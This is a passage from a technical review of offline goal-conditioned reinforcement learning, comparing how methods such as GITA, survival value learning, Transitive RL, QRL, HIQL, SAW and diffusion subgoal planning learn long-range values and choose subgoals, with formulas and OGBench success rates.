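$$A_k=\gamma^{(d-\Delta)/k}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{\Delta/k}}{1-\gamma}$$

The left-hand factor, called reachability, measures how much signal remains after discounting from the goal back to the subgoal. It rises towards 1 as k grows. The right-hand factor, called resolution, measures how sharply the value separates the subgoal from the current state. It falls towards 0 as k grows, because a subgoal 25 steps ahead is only a fraction of a transition away once k is much larger than 25. The table shows both factors for γ = 0.99 and Δ = 25.

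| Steps to the goal | k | Reachability | Resolution | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.0084 | 22.2 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.385 | 4.90 | 1.89 |
| 500 | 25 | 0.826 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.778 | 22.2 | 17.3 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.951 | 4.90 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.990 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At 500 steps, merging five steps makes the advantage ten times as large. At 50 steps, it reduces the advantage to about a quarter. When Δ is much smaller than d, the best choice is

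$$k\approx-d\ln\gamma$$

which is about 5 for a goal 500 steps away and 30 for one 3,000 steps away. At 50 steps the formula gives about 0.5, so the agent should not merge any steps.

Dutenhefner and colleagues tested this by training a separate value for each k and measuring its correlation with true progress, which they call the advantage–progress correlation. A correlation of 1 means the advantages put the subgoals in exactly the right order, and 0 means they carry no information about that order.

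In PointMaze, the correlation for k = 8 was still about 0.5 at twice the distance where the one-step correlation had fallen to zero. The best k grew with the distance to the goal in every environment tested, but it reached only 3 in AntMaze, compared with 13 in HumanoidMaze. The formula is therefore a better guide to how k should change with distance than to its exact value on a new task.

Their method, Generalized Implicit Temporal Abstraction (GITA), avoids choosing one k by giving it to the value network as an extra input. Each training example draws k at random, with small values more likely, and the target uses the network's own estimate for the same k. The policy that chooses subgoals then learns by imitation, weighting each recorded subgoal by

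$$W=\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K}\exp(\beta A_k),\qquad \mathcal K=\{3,5,8,13,21\}$$

where β sets how strongly the advantage counts, usually 3. A subgoal that makes no progress gets a weight of 1. Consider a subgoal 25 steps ahead when the goal is 2,000 steps away. With correct values and γ = 0.99, the five terms are 1.03, 1.32, 2.17, 3.48 and 4.00, and their average is 2.4. With an ordinary one-step value, the weight would differ from 1 by less than a millionth. The larger step sizes dominate far from the goal and the smaller ones close to it, so the method never has to estimate the distance.

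The network needs k as an input. When Dutenhefner and colleagues removed it but kept training on varied step sizes, success in the giant PointMaze with navigate data dropped from 82% to 40%. Using only the largest of the five advantages also performed significantly worse overall than averaging the weights.

Over 23 OGBench tasks, GITA's average success rate was 25 percentage points higher than HIQL's and 7 points higher than that of OTA with shared settings. On the 13 state-based mazes that both papers cover, OTA with Ahn and colleagues' tuning averaged 73%, the same as GITA. GITA's main benefit over OTA is therefore that it needs no search for k.

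GITA does need tuning, and Dutenhefner and colleagues searched for a suitable γ for each task. With stitch data in the giant AntMaze, GITA succeeded 42% of the time at γ = 0.98, 17% at 0.99 and never at 0.995. In the giant HumanoidMaze, the corresponding rates were 10%, 61% and 68%. Discounting may not be the only reason for these differences, because GITA also uses γ to set the distribution of k. At γ = 0.995, the average k is 200, the length of an entire stitch recording in AntMaze, so many of the merged transitions are cut short when the recording ends.

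Neither method helps with moving objects when the agent receives exact measurements instead of images. In Scene, GCIQL, which uses no subgoals and merges no steps, succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 38% for HIQL, 26% for GITA and 22% for OTA. Dutenhefner and colleagues blame hierarchical methods in general, but HIQL is also hierarchical and does better than GITA and OTA, so merging steps seems to make things worse here. That is plausible, since the longest task in Scene takes only about 400 steps.

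### Adding rewards along the way

Another approach keeps single steps and rewards the agent for progress, so the value no longer depends on one distant reward. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives these intermediate rewards from the recordings.

They first train a generative model to predict which states the recorded behaviour will visit after a given state and action, with later visits counting less. This weighted distribution of future states is called the occupancy measure. The reward for a state and action is the negative of the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the occupancy measure and the goal. Because the goal is a single point, that squared distance equals the average squared distance from the predicted future states to the goal. In practice, they train a network on an easier quantity that bounds this distance up to a constant. An ordinary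 TD method then learns a value from these rewards.

The prediction helps with states just across a wall from the goal, where GCIVL's values were inaccurate. If most recordings that pass through such a state lead away from the goal, the state's predicted future is far from the goal. When Venugopal and colleagues gave the agent an extra reward simply for being close to the goal, GCIQL did worse than it did without one.

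#### A simulated test of misordered values

Venugopal and colleagues argue that the added rewards keep the values in order. They calculated the values along five expert paths in the giant AntMaze, adding random noise at each step in proportion to the value, and counted how often the value fell when the agent moved forward. With the original reward, the value fell often even when the noise was only 0.05% of the value. With the added rewards, it fell about a tenth as often at low noise levels.

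As in the corridor example with proportional errors, the result for the original reward depends on the reward convention. With −1 per step and γ = 0.99, noise of 0.05% exceeds the difference between the values of neighbouring states more than about 300 steps from the goal. With +1 at the goal, the same noise would almost never reverse their order. The test also uses simulated errors, so it illustrates how the rewards might help but does not measure their effect in a trained critic.

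#### Results and limits

The success rates are stronger evidence. Adding the new rewards to GCIQL raised its average success rate across 13 OGBench datasets from 20% to 44%. The rate rose from 0% to 56% in the giant AntMaze, from 7% to 37% with three blocks, and from 51% to 80% in Scene. Go-Fresh, which derives its rewards from shortest paths through a graph of recorded states, averaged 36%. The new rewards also matched or beat the alternatives on three control tasks built from data recorded at a fusion reactor.

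Venugopal and colleagues also tried OTA's updates in GCIQL, without subgoals. This version averaged 23% and scored 0% on the large AntMaze with explore data, where the original OTA reaches 75%. So merging steps doesn't automatically work in another method. In GCIQL, the critic scores individual actions, and after one recorded action the next k−1 are whatever the near-random behaviour policy did.

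The proof that the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged assumes that the goal is reachable and places conditions on how the environment behaves and how well the data cover it. The occupancy model also uses its own prediction for the next state as a training target, so errors can still accumulate in that model even if the rewards make the value easier to learn.

The method needs careful tuning. With an expectile setting of 0.6, it succeeded 56% of the time in the giant AntMaze but only 4% on the three-block task. With a setting of 0.9, the rates were 1% and 37%. Venugopal and colleagues expect it to struggle on tasks such as a long combination lock, where almost every state leads to a future far from the goal. The method scored only about 20% on the two larger button puzzles.

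### Predicting when the agent will arrive

An agent can avoid bootstrapping altogether by learning from the arrival times in the recordings. *SVL* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) does this with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. In survival value learning (SVL), the event is reaching the goal.

Let S(t) be the probability that the agent still hasn't reached the goal after t steps. With a reward of −1 per step, the value is

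$$V(s,g)=-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t S(t)$$

If half the trips from a state take two steps and half take four, then with γ = 0.9 the value is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.729), or about −2.67. The network predicts the hazard, the probability of arriving at step t if the agent hasn't arrived earlier. Multiplying the probabilities of not arriving at each step up to t gives S(t), the probability that the agent still hasn't arrived after t steps. To cover thousands of steps, SVL groups late arrival times into wider and wider intervals.

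Training maximizes the probability of the recorded arrival times. It also uses recordings that never reach the goal, since one that ends after 200 steps shows that the trip takes more than 200. In survival analysis, such recordings are called censored. The method assumes that the time at which a recording stops is independent of the arrival time. A fixed time limit satisfies this assumption, but ending an episode because the robot fell over does not.

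The method is called HSVL when combined with HIQL's two policies. In the giant HumanoidMaze with navigate data, HSVL succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 12% for HIQL. In the giant AntMaze, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 65% for HIQL. Because the two methods differ mainly in how they learn the value, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues attribute the difference in success to the absence of accumulated errors in HSVL.

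Because of discounting, however, even perfect values carry little signal at that range. With γ = 0.995, β = 3 and a goal 2,000 steps away, a subgoal 100 steps ahead gets an imitation weight of only 1.017, compared with 1 for a subgoal that makes no progress. Far from the goal, the policy therefore mostly copies recorded subgoals whatever their value. A more accurate value may help mainly because it doesn't give large weights to bad subgoals.

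That would also fit the results on short recordings. With stitch data, HSVL did worse than HIQL in every AntMaze size, scoring 31% against HIQL's 67% in the large maze and 0% against 2% in the giant one. SVL learns how long the recorded behaviour took and has no step that joins two recordings into a longer route. However, in the large HumanoidMaze with stitch data, HSVL scored slightly higher than HIQL, 34% against 28%.

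Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also compared SVL with CRL, which doesn't bootstrap either, using the same policy and no subgoals. SVL had a much higher success rate in the giant HumanoidMaze (45% to 7%) but a lower one in the giant AntMaze (43% to 50%). CRL's published success rate in that AntMaze was 16%, which tripled when they reran it with a different implementation and a deeper policy network. Differences that large between scores from separate papers may therefore have little to do with how the agent learns its values.

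### Building long values out of short ones

If the agent knows how far it is from A to C and from C to E, it can work out the distance from A to E in one calculation. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, base a training rule on this idea. With a reward of 1 on arrival and no chance events, the value is $\gamma^d$, so adding distances means multiplying values:

$$V(s,g)\;\leftarrow\;\max_w V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

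In the five-state corridor with γ = 0.9, the values from A to C and from C to E are both 0.81, and their product is 0.656, the correct value from A to E. Each update can double the distance covered. If the intermediate state w is always halfway, learning a value spanning 1,000 steps takes about ten rounds of updates instead of 1,000.

The halving method needs fewer rounds but can accumulate as much error as one-step learning, because each product combines the errors of both halves. If every estimate adds an error of 0.1 steps in the same direction, the total over 1,000 steps is about 100 steps with either method, since both need about 1,000 joins. The halving method accumulates less error if short distances are easier to learn. If the error at each join is 1% of the distance, one-step learning accumulates about 5,000 steps of error and halving only about 100, because most joins in one-step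 learning involve a long distance to the goal, whereas half of those in the halving method connect neighbouring steps.

Transitive RL therefore gives more weight to short segments during training. The maximum over w would pick whichever intermediate state the network overestimates most, so Park and colleagues replace it with an expectile loss and only consider states that lie between the start and the goal in the same recording. Earlier ways of controlling the maximum had a success rate of zero on most of their simulated robot tasks. They report that Transitive RL often did better than TD and Monte Carlo methods on robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps, using datasets of up to a billion transitions.

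#### When the environment is random

The rule assumes that repeating a recorded action leads to the same state. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows the error that results when this is false. In its example, a teleporter sends the agent, with equal probability, to a place one step from the goal or a place ten steps from it, so the whole trip takes either 2 or 11 steps. With γ = 0.99, the correct value is 0.938, but the rule converges to 0.980, the value of a 2-step trip. It treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, and more data doesn't correct the mistake.

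Transitive RL trains the value for a state and goal only if a single recording passes through both. For any other pair, the network's estimate depends entirely on generalisation, even where two recordings cross and an agent could reach the goal by switching from one to the other.

Chowdhury and colleagues address both problems by adding ordinary one-step TD targets, which average over the possible outcomes of an action and work for any goal in the dataset. When both kinds of target exist, their method uses the larger one. It also corrects for the fact that the agent happened to reach any goal taken from later in a recording. They report that the method had the highest average success rate of those they compared on 19 OGBench tasks. When the goal is on another recording, though, the reward's influence still has to spread back one step at a time to the point where the recordings meet, so the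 method still needs part of the long chain of updates.

### Learning a distance directly

The triangle inequality behind Transitive RL can also be built into the network. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys this inequality, so the distance through an intermediate state is never shorter than the direct distance. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ between the two directions of travel, which suits a robot that can drop down a ledge but not climb back up.

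QRL trains a network of this kind to output the undiscounted number of steps to the goal. As Ahn and colleagues describe it, training makes the distances between states as large as possible while keeping the distance between consecutive recorded states to at most one step. In the corridor, the distance from A to E grows to 4, the most that the four one-step limits allow. The value is the negative of the distance, so its gradient is one per step everywhere.

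The recordings must cover every part of the route, but no single recording has to contain the whole route, because the triangle inequality connects short pieces. Each recorded step must also be repeatable. In the teleporter example, the two one-step limits on the lucky route would again hold the distance at 2. Chowdhury and colleagues cite later work on quasimetric distances that remain valid when outcomes are random.

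QRL works best when the state is simple. In the large PointMaze with stitch data, where the state is a position, it succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 72% for GITA. Its success rate falls to 18% in the large AntMaze with stitch data and 3% in the large HumanoidMaze. This fits Ahn and colleagues' view that QRL's training objective is hard to optimise for complex states. Even with HIQL's policies, QRL's values gave success rates of only 5% to 6% on two image-based manipulation tasks. Dutenhefner and colleagues mention a 2026 method that trains such distances on observed returns over several steps, which is another way to improve them at long range.

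### Matching the method to the recordings

The table compares success rates in percent. OTA's scores are those with shared settings, and a dash means the papers discussed here give no score.

| Task and data | HIQL | OTA | GITA | Occupancy rewards | HSVL | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze large, stitch | 13 | 46 | 72 | – | – | 84 |
| AntMaze giant, navigate | 65 | 70 | 78 | 56 | 74 | 14 |
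| AntMaze giant, stitch | 2 | 29 | 38 | – | 0 | 0 |
| HumanoidMaze giant, navigate | 12 | 91 | 89 | – | 81 | 1 |
| AntMaze giant from images, navigate | 6 | 8 | 21 | – | 61 | 0 |
| Two blocks, play | 6 | 3 | 3 | 45 | – | 1 |
| Scene, play | 38 | 22 | 26 | 80 | – | 5 |

Merging steps is the safest choice for a robot with many joints when the recordings are much shorter than the task. GITA avoids a search over k, while OTA is simpler if all the goals are about equally far away. SVL is worth trying when single recordings cover most of the distance, especially with camera images. CRL also does well on the image-based AntMaze, at 47%, which suggests that bootstrapping works especially poorly there. Transitive RL suits long recordings too, if actions have predictable results.

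QRL is a good option for navigation with only a few state variables. For tasks that involve moving objects, occupancy rewards have the best results in the table, but part of their lead may come from the policy. They were tested with GCIQL, which chooses actions directly and scores 40% with two blocks even without occupancy rewards. HIQL, OTA and GITA must first propose subgoals, and on those two tasks that step seems to hurt performance more than it helps.

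## Acting through nearby subgoals

A learned value may fail to rank states correctly 1,000 steps from the goal but still be accurate over the last few dozen steps. When Ahn and colleagues' oracle supplied the next maze cell as a subgoal, short-range values were enough to guide the robot through the whole maze. An agent without an oracle has to find its own subgoals. It can compare states many steps apart to choose a subgoal on the way to the distant goal, then compare neighbouring states to choose an action that leads to the subgoal.

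### One value, two policies

Park and colleagues built HIQL on this idea in 2023. HIQL learns a single goal-conditioned value V(s,g) by one-step TD learning and trains two policies from it. The high-level policy takes the current state and the final goal and proposes a subgoal, which is a state about k steps ahead. The low-level policy takes the current state and that subgoal and outputs an action.

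Both policies learn by weighted imitation. For each recorded state $s_t$, the state k steps later in the same recording serves as an example of a subgoal, and the recorded action as an example of an action. Each example gets a weight of $e^{\beta A}$, where A is its advantage and β is a fixed setting. The high-level and low-level advantages are

$$A^h=V(s_{t+k},g)-V(s_t,g)\qquad\qquad A^\ell=V(s_{t+1},s_{t+k})-V(s_t,s_{t+k})$$

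$A^h$ measures how much closer the subgoal is to the final goal, and $A^\ell$ measures how much closer the next state is to the subgoal. One network computes all four values, but $A^\ell$ uses the subgoal in place of the final goal, so the low-level policy depends only on short-range values. The exact advantages also include the rewards collected on the way and the discounting of the later value. Park and colleagues left these out and found almost no difference in performance.

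Predicting an entire future state is difficult, especially from camera images, so the high-level policy predicts a code of ten numbers taken from a layer inside the value network. At test time the agent runs both policies at every step, so the subgoal keeps moving ahead of it. Keeping the same subgoal for several steps made no significant difference.

Only the low-level policy has to be trained on recordings that include actions. When Park and colleagues removed the actions from 75% of the recordings, HIQL's success rate in a large AntMaze stayed at about 88%, but in a maze twice the size it dropped from 53% to 38%.

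### The corridor with two policies

Park and colleagues explain the benefit with the undiscounted corridor described earlier, in which each value has an independent error proportional to its size. Suppose the goal is T = 50 steps away, errors are typically σ = 10% of the value, and subgoals are k = 7 steps away. A flat policy, which chooses actions directly for the final goal, compares states 49 and 51 steps from the goal, while the high-level policy compares subgoals 43 and 57 steps from it.

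| Decision | Distances compared | True difference | Typical error in the difference | Chance of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy chooses a step | 49 and 51 | 2 | 7.1 | 39% |
| High-level policy chooses a subgoal | 43 and 57 | 14 | 7.1 | 2.5% |
| Low-level policy chooses a step | 6 and 8 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.3% |

The high-level policy faces the same noise as the flat policy, but the difference it has to detect is seven times as large. The low-level policy has to detect a difference of only 2, but its values are small and so are their errors. The probability that the agent takes a wrong step is at most the sum of the two policies' error probabilities:

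$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{(T/k)^2+1}}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{k^2+1}}\right)$$

Here that comes to about 5%, compared with 39% for the flat policy.

A nearer subgoal makes the high-level choice harder, and a more distant one does the same to the low-level choice. The two choices are equally reliable when k is the square root of T, which is why a subgoal 7 steps away works well for a goal 50 steps away. With that k, the formula implies that a value can guide the agent for roughly 1/σ² steps instead of 1/σ. For errors of 1%, that is 10,000 steps instead of 100.

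Subgoals help much less if discounting causes the problem. With γ = 0.99 and a fixed error of 0.1% of the span, neighbouring states become indistinguishable about 230 steps from the goal. A subgoal 25 steps closer than the current state extends the range to about 560 steps, and one 100 steps closer extends it to about 740. A 1,000-step maze would still be out of range, so subgoals can't fully replace a better long-range value.

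### HIQL's results in mazes

Park and colleagues tested the explanation in Procgen Maze, a set of randomly generated mazes that the agent sees as images. They measured how often a policy chose the correct action when the goal was at least 50 steps away. On mazes outside the training data, HIQL was right 59.9% of the time and a flat policy 47.5%. A method with two policies but subgoals only one step ahead was right 47.2% of the time, so splitting the policy in two didn't help by itself. The subgoals also had to be more than one step ahead. Accuracy varied by about ten percentage points between training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

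The AntMaze experiments used a benchmark older than OGBench, plus an "ultra" maze twice the size of the older benchmark's largest maze. The table gives success rates in percent for methods with and without a learned value. "Diverse" and "play" are two sets of recordings.

| Maze and data | Flat imitation | Two-level imitation | Flat policy with a value | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, diverse | 20 | 64 | 51 | 88 |
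| Large, play | 23 | 65 | 57 | 86 |
| Ultra, diverse | 14 | 39 | 22 | 53 |
| Ultra, play | 21 | 38 | 30 | 39 |

HIQL did much better than the flat policy in the large mazes. But two-level imitation, which learns no value, also did far better than flat imitation. A clearer signal from the value can't explain that improvement, so subgoals must also help in some other way. On the last dataset, HIQL barely beat two-level imitation, although a version of HIQL that predicted whole states instead of codes reached 56%.

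Park and colleagues concede that errors may not be independent in continuous environments. If the errors on either side of the agent had a correlation of 0.99, the flat policy in the corridor would take a wrong step about 0.3% of the time instead of 39%, so a second policy would have little to improve.

HIQL's success rates were the highest reported for the large and ultra mazes at the time, but later methods have surpassed HIQL on OGBench. OTA and GITA improved its long-range value and kept its two policies. Other researchers have changed how the agent uses subgoals, and their experiments help show why subgoals work.

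### Better examples as well as clearer values

Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, isolated the effect of HIQL's clearer signal. They trained a flat policy to reach the final goal but scored each recorded action by its progress towards a nearby subgoal, proposed by a high-level policy like HIQL's. In the large AntMaze, this policy succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 16% for an ordinary flat policy and 90% for HIQL without the subgoal codes. The clearer signal therefore accounted for about half of the improvement, which suggests that noisy long-range comparisons were not the only problem.

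The training statistics suggested a reason for the rest. On average, the recorded actions had much lower advantages in the new method than in HIQL. HIQL trains its low-level policy on subgoals that the recorded trajectory reached k steps later, so the recorded action was usually a reasonable step towards them. A subgoal proposed by the new method may lie in a direction that the recorded trajectory never went.

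For example, suppose recordings leave a crossroads by each of its four exits equally often. If each training subgoal comes from 25 steps later in the same recording, nearly every recorded action is a good example of how to reach its subgoal. If the subgoal always lies beyond one particular exit, only a quarter of the actions are good examples. Weighted imitation can only ignore the rest, so the policy needs about four times as much data. Zhou and Kao conclude that training on nearby subgoals also makes better use of the data, which is consistent with two-level imitation succeeding without any learned value.

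### Moving the benefit into a single policy

An action that is right for a subgoal on the best route is also right for the final goal. Zhou and Kao use this fact to train a flat policy, and they call the technique policy bootstrapping. They first train a short-range policy on subgoals k steps ahead. The flat policy then learns to choose the same actions for the distant goal that the short-range policy chooses for a good subgoal on the way.

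Their method, subgoal advantage-weighted policy bootstrapping (SAW), takes each subgoal w from the same recording as the current state and maximises

$$e^{\alpha A(s,a,g)}\log\pi(a\mid s,g)\;-\;e^{\beta A(s,w,g)}\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,g)\,\|\,\pi_{sub}(\cdot\mid s,w)\big)$$

The left-hand term is ordinary weighted imitation. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the flat policy's action probabilities differ from those of the short-range policy $\pi_{sub}$. The factor $e^{\beta A(s,w,g)}$ gives this difference more weight when the subgoal $w$ is closer to the goal $g$ than the state $s$ is, as measured by V(w,g) − V(s,g). After training, the agent uses only the flat policy, so it doesn't need to propose subgoals.

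Proposing subgoals is hard when a state has many dimensions. An earlier method, RIS, trained a flat policy in a similar way but on generated subgoals. Zhou and Kao's offline version of RIS did much worse than SAW. HIQL avoids some of the difficulty by predicting codes, but Zhou and Kao found that using those codes as subgoals limited performance in giant mazes.

SAW succeeded 73% of the time in the giant AntMaze and 35% in the giant HumanoidMaze, compared with HIQL's 65% and 12%. In the large HumanoidMaze, SAW succeeded 46% of the time and HIQL 49%. SAW also uses extra network layers modelled on HIQL's, which Zhou and Kao call critical for good performance with the legged robots, so its lead over ordinary flat methods doesn't come from the training rule alone. All 20 datasets contained navigate or play recordings, so the results don't show how well SAW handles the short stitch recordings.

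The method still uses long-range values to weight the subgoals, so like HIQL, it is weak where those values are almost flat. The problem is worse when the value fails to train at all. With camera images in the giant AntMaze, value training diverged for both HIQL and SAW, and SAW succeeded only 10% of the time.

### How distant training goals weaken a policy

Nearby training goals have another advantage. When Zhou and colleagues tested policies with a perfect series of nearby subgoals, those trained on distant goals still did worse than those trained on nearby ones. The 2026 paper calls this an informational curse of horizon and attributes it to distant goals revealing less about the recorded action.

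Suppose a robot arm has to put three blocks in place, and the recordings start with each block equally often. A state from a few seconds later shows which block the arm picked up first, which amounts to log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of information. The final arrangement is the same whatever the order, so it gives no information about the first action. A policy trained only with final arrangements as goals therefore gains nothing from using the goal to choose the first block.

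The conditional mutual information $I(A;G\mid S)$ measures how much knowing the goal G reduces uncertainty about the action A when the state S is already known. For goals k and k′ steps ahead, with k′ greater than k,

$$I(A_t;S_{t+k}\mid S_t)\;\ge\;I(A_t;S_{t+k'}\mid S_t)$$

The action can affect the later state only through the earlier one, so the later state can't contain more information about the action than the earlier state does. Information is lost whenever different paths merge, either because taking the same steps in a different order leads to the same result or because the agent corrects an early mistake.

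The proof assumes that the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state. That isn't strictly true of OGBench's maze recordings, in which an expert heads for a goal that isn't part of the state. A distant state could therefore reveal where the expert was going and why it chose an action.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the ideal policy for a given set of training goals can differ from one that ignores the goal. Writing $\pi^*$ for the ideal policy and μ for the average recorded behaviour in each state,

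$$\mathbb E\big[D_{TV}(\pi^*,\mu)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E[\Delta_Q^2]}{8\alpha^2}+I(A;G\mid S)$$

where $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. $\Delta_Q$ is the gap between the highest and lowest action values, and α sets how strongly the policy sticks to recorded behaviour. Discounting shrinks the first term on the right as goals get farther away, and merging paths shrink the second. Imitation has only the second term to rely on, which fits its larger losses in the experiments.

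This limit explains why a policy might ignore distant goals, but not why it would also ignore nearby ones. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much a small change in the state or the goal altered the actions of trained networks. Policies trained on more distant goals were less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state, even when the goal was near. The networks use the same weights for all goals, so training on uninformative goals can also make them less sensitive to informative ones.

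They also replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the training goals with unrelated states from the dataset. This directly removes the goal's information about the action, without relying on distance within a recording. Performance fell consistently with every method, as did sensitivity to the goal. HIQL's low-level policy avoids most of this problem because it never trains on a goal more than k steps ahead.

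### Copying what the short-range policy responds to

The proposed remedy is to make the long-range policy respond to the state in the same way as a short-range one. SAW already copies the short-range policy's actions. Sobolev bootstrapping also copies how those actions change when the state changes slightly, by adding a penalty of

$$e^{A(s,w,g)}\left\|\frac{\partial\pi(s,g)}{\partial s}-\frac{\partial\pi_{sub}(s,w)}{\partial s}\right\|^2$$

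The name comes from Sobolev training, an earlier technique for matching a network's derivatives as well as its outputs. The penalty covers only the derivatives with respect to the state, since the two policies receive different goals, but it still made the long-range policy more sensitive to its goal. In a task with three blocks, the policy also responded mainly to the block it had to move next, whereas SAW's responses were spread over all three.

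The table gives success rates in percent. The maze results are for navigate data.

| Task | HIQL | SAW | SAW with Sobolev bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze giant | 65 | 73 | 87 |
| HumanoidMaze giant | 12 | 35 | 39 |
| Two blocks | 6 | 40 | 57 |
| Three blocks | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Four blocks | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Scene | 38 | 63 | 74 |
| Puzzle with 16 buttons | 7 | 26 | 41 |

A test with a single block to move gives the best evidence that distance isn't the only problem. SAW succeeded 76% of the time when that block was alone on the table, but only 18% when two other blocks lay nearby and 2% when three did, even though moving the block takes about as long in each case. Sobolev bootstrapping raised success to 74% with two other blocks and 35% with three. Simpler penalties, which made the policy less sensitive to the state in general, left success at 17 to 24% with two and 1 to 2% with three.

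Zhou and colleagues caution that differences in network design may explain part of the gains in mazes, and that the method needs much more computation. The method also scores only 15% on the nine-button puzzle, where GCIQL, which doesn't use subgoals, scores 95%.

### Replacing the high-level comparison

HIQL's high-level policy still has to compare values far from the goal. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a hierarchy reduces the noise in this comparison but doesn't eliminate it. They calculate the exact probability of a wrong step in the corridor:

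$$p_\ell+(1-2p_\ell)\,p_h$$

where $p_h$ and $p_\ell$ are the error probabilities of the high-level and low-level policies. This is slightly below the earlier bound because two mistakes cancel, as when the agent steps away from a subgoal that lies in the wrong direction. With k fixed at 7 and σ at 0.1, moving the goal from 50 to 500 steps away raises the probability of a wrong step from about 5% to 42%. The low-level policy is as reliable as before, but the high-level policy is close to guessing.

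Their method, diffusion subgoal planning (DSP), trains a generative model to produce the states that recordings reached k steps later. During training, the model sometimes receives the goal and sometimes doesn't, so it learns where recordings usually go and where those that reach the goal go. At test time, DSP exaggerates the difference between the two. The probability of a subgoal w becomes proportional to

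$$p(w\mid s)\left(\frac{p(w\mid s,g)}{p(w\mid s)}\right)^{\omega}$$

where ω sets the strength of this guidance. Suppose half of all recordings turn left at a junction, but 80% of those that later reach the goal do. With ω = 1, the agent chooses the left turn 80% of the time, and with ω = 3, about 98%. DSP keeps HIQL's low-level policy and its short-range values.

Choosing a subgoal doesn't require a network to estimate the value of a distant goal, but the choice still depends on something close to such an estimate. Zhang and colleagues show that the ratio in the formula equals the value of choosing w divided by the value of the current state, both under the recorded behaviour. They acknowledge that the generated subgoals may get worse when the task is longer or the data cover less of the environment. DSP beats HIQL in the corridor only if its chance of choosing the wrong direction is below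 $p_h$, which the proof doesn't establish.

Zhang and colleagues reran the other methods for comparison, which is why HIQL's success rates differ from those above. Rates are in percent. GCIVL is the flat method that uses the same kind of value as HIQL.

| Task | GCIVL | HIQL | OTA | DSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze giant | 1 | 5 | 69 | 43 |
| AntMaze giant | 0 | 58 | 68 | 69 |
| HumanoidMaze large | 3 | 24 | 76 | 69 |
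| HumanoidMaze giant | 0 | 5 | 81 | 66 |
| Two blocks | 32 | 4 | 2 | 31 |
| Scene | 45 | 37 | 23 | 63 |

DSP did much better than HIQL on every task in the table, which supports the argument that HIQL's high-level comparison is a weak point. But OTA also compares values at the high level, and it did better than DSP in three of the four mazes. An agent can therefore choose subgoals well using long-range values if it learns those values differently from HIQL. Generated subgoals have a clearer advantage in tasks with objects, where OTA's values helped little.

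Stronger guidance can also produce subgoals that the agent can't reach. Zhang and colleagues varied ω without changing the trained networks and measured how often a subgoal was both valid and reached.

| ω | AntMaze giant: subgoals reached (%) | AntMaze giant: success (%) | Scene: subgoals reached (%) | Scene: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 46 | 92 | 36 |
| 3 | 62 | 69 | 91 | 50 |
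| 5 | 52 | 56 | 87 | 63 |
| 10 | 41 | 27 | 45 | 35 |

The success rate peaks at an intermediate ω. With weak guidance, the agent reaches more of its subgoals, but fewer of them lead to the goal.

### Searching a graph of stored states

An agent can also avoid long-range comparisons by adding up short distances. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) treats stored states as points in a graph and uses learned values to set the edge lengths. The method leaves out edges above a maximum length, finds the shortest path to the goal and gives the policy the next point on that path as a subgoal. Opryshko and colleagues apply the idea to offline agents by searching over recorded states at test time, without further training.

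Adding short estimates can be much more accurate than using one long estimate. If errors are typically 10% of the distance, a direct estimate of 1,000 steps is off by about 100. If the same distance is split into 40 edges of 25 steps, each edge's estimate is off by about 2.5 steps, and the total is off by only about 16 steps if those errors are independent.

In practice, the search loses some of that accuracy because it favours edges that the network underestimates. If the network estimates 25 steps between two states on opposite sides of a wall that are really 500 steps apart, the search may send every route in that part of the maze through the wall. The agent then gets stuck there, even if all the other edges are correct.

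The maximum edge length has to stay within the range where the value is reliable. In the consistency checks described earlier, Opryshko and colleagues found far smaller violations among nearby states than among randomly chosen ones, so short edges are a better basis for a path.

The graph also needs stored states along the whole route. A few thousand stored states may cover a maze, but a 24-button puzzle has nearly 17 million patterns. A graph with 1,000 stored states has about a million possible edges, and one with 10,000 has about 100 million. Park and colleagues mention the computation required as a drawback of graph search, as do Zhang and colleagues. Graph search is most attractive in a maze where short-range values are good and long-range ones are not.

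### Choosing the subgoal distance

The square-root rule from the corridor gives a first guess of about 32 steps for a 1,000-step task and 55 for a 3,000-step one. Park and colleagues tried subgoal distances of 1, 5, 15, 25, 50 and 100 steps in AntMaze and two robot-arm environments. HIQL generally did best between 25 and 50 steps, reasonably well at other distances above 5, and poorly at 5 or below. They used only 3 steps in Procgen Maze, where each step covers much more of the maze. Zhou and Kao used 25 steps for all their mazes and 10 for moving objects.

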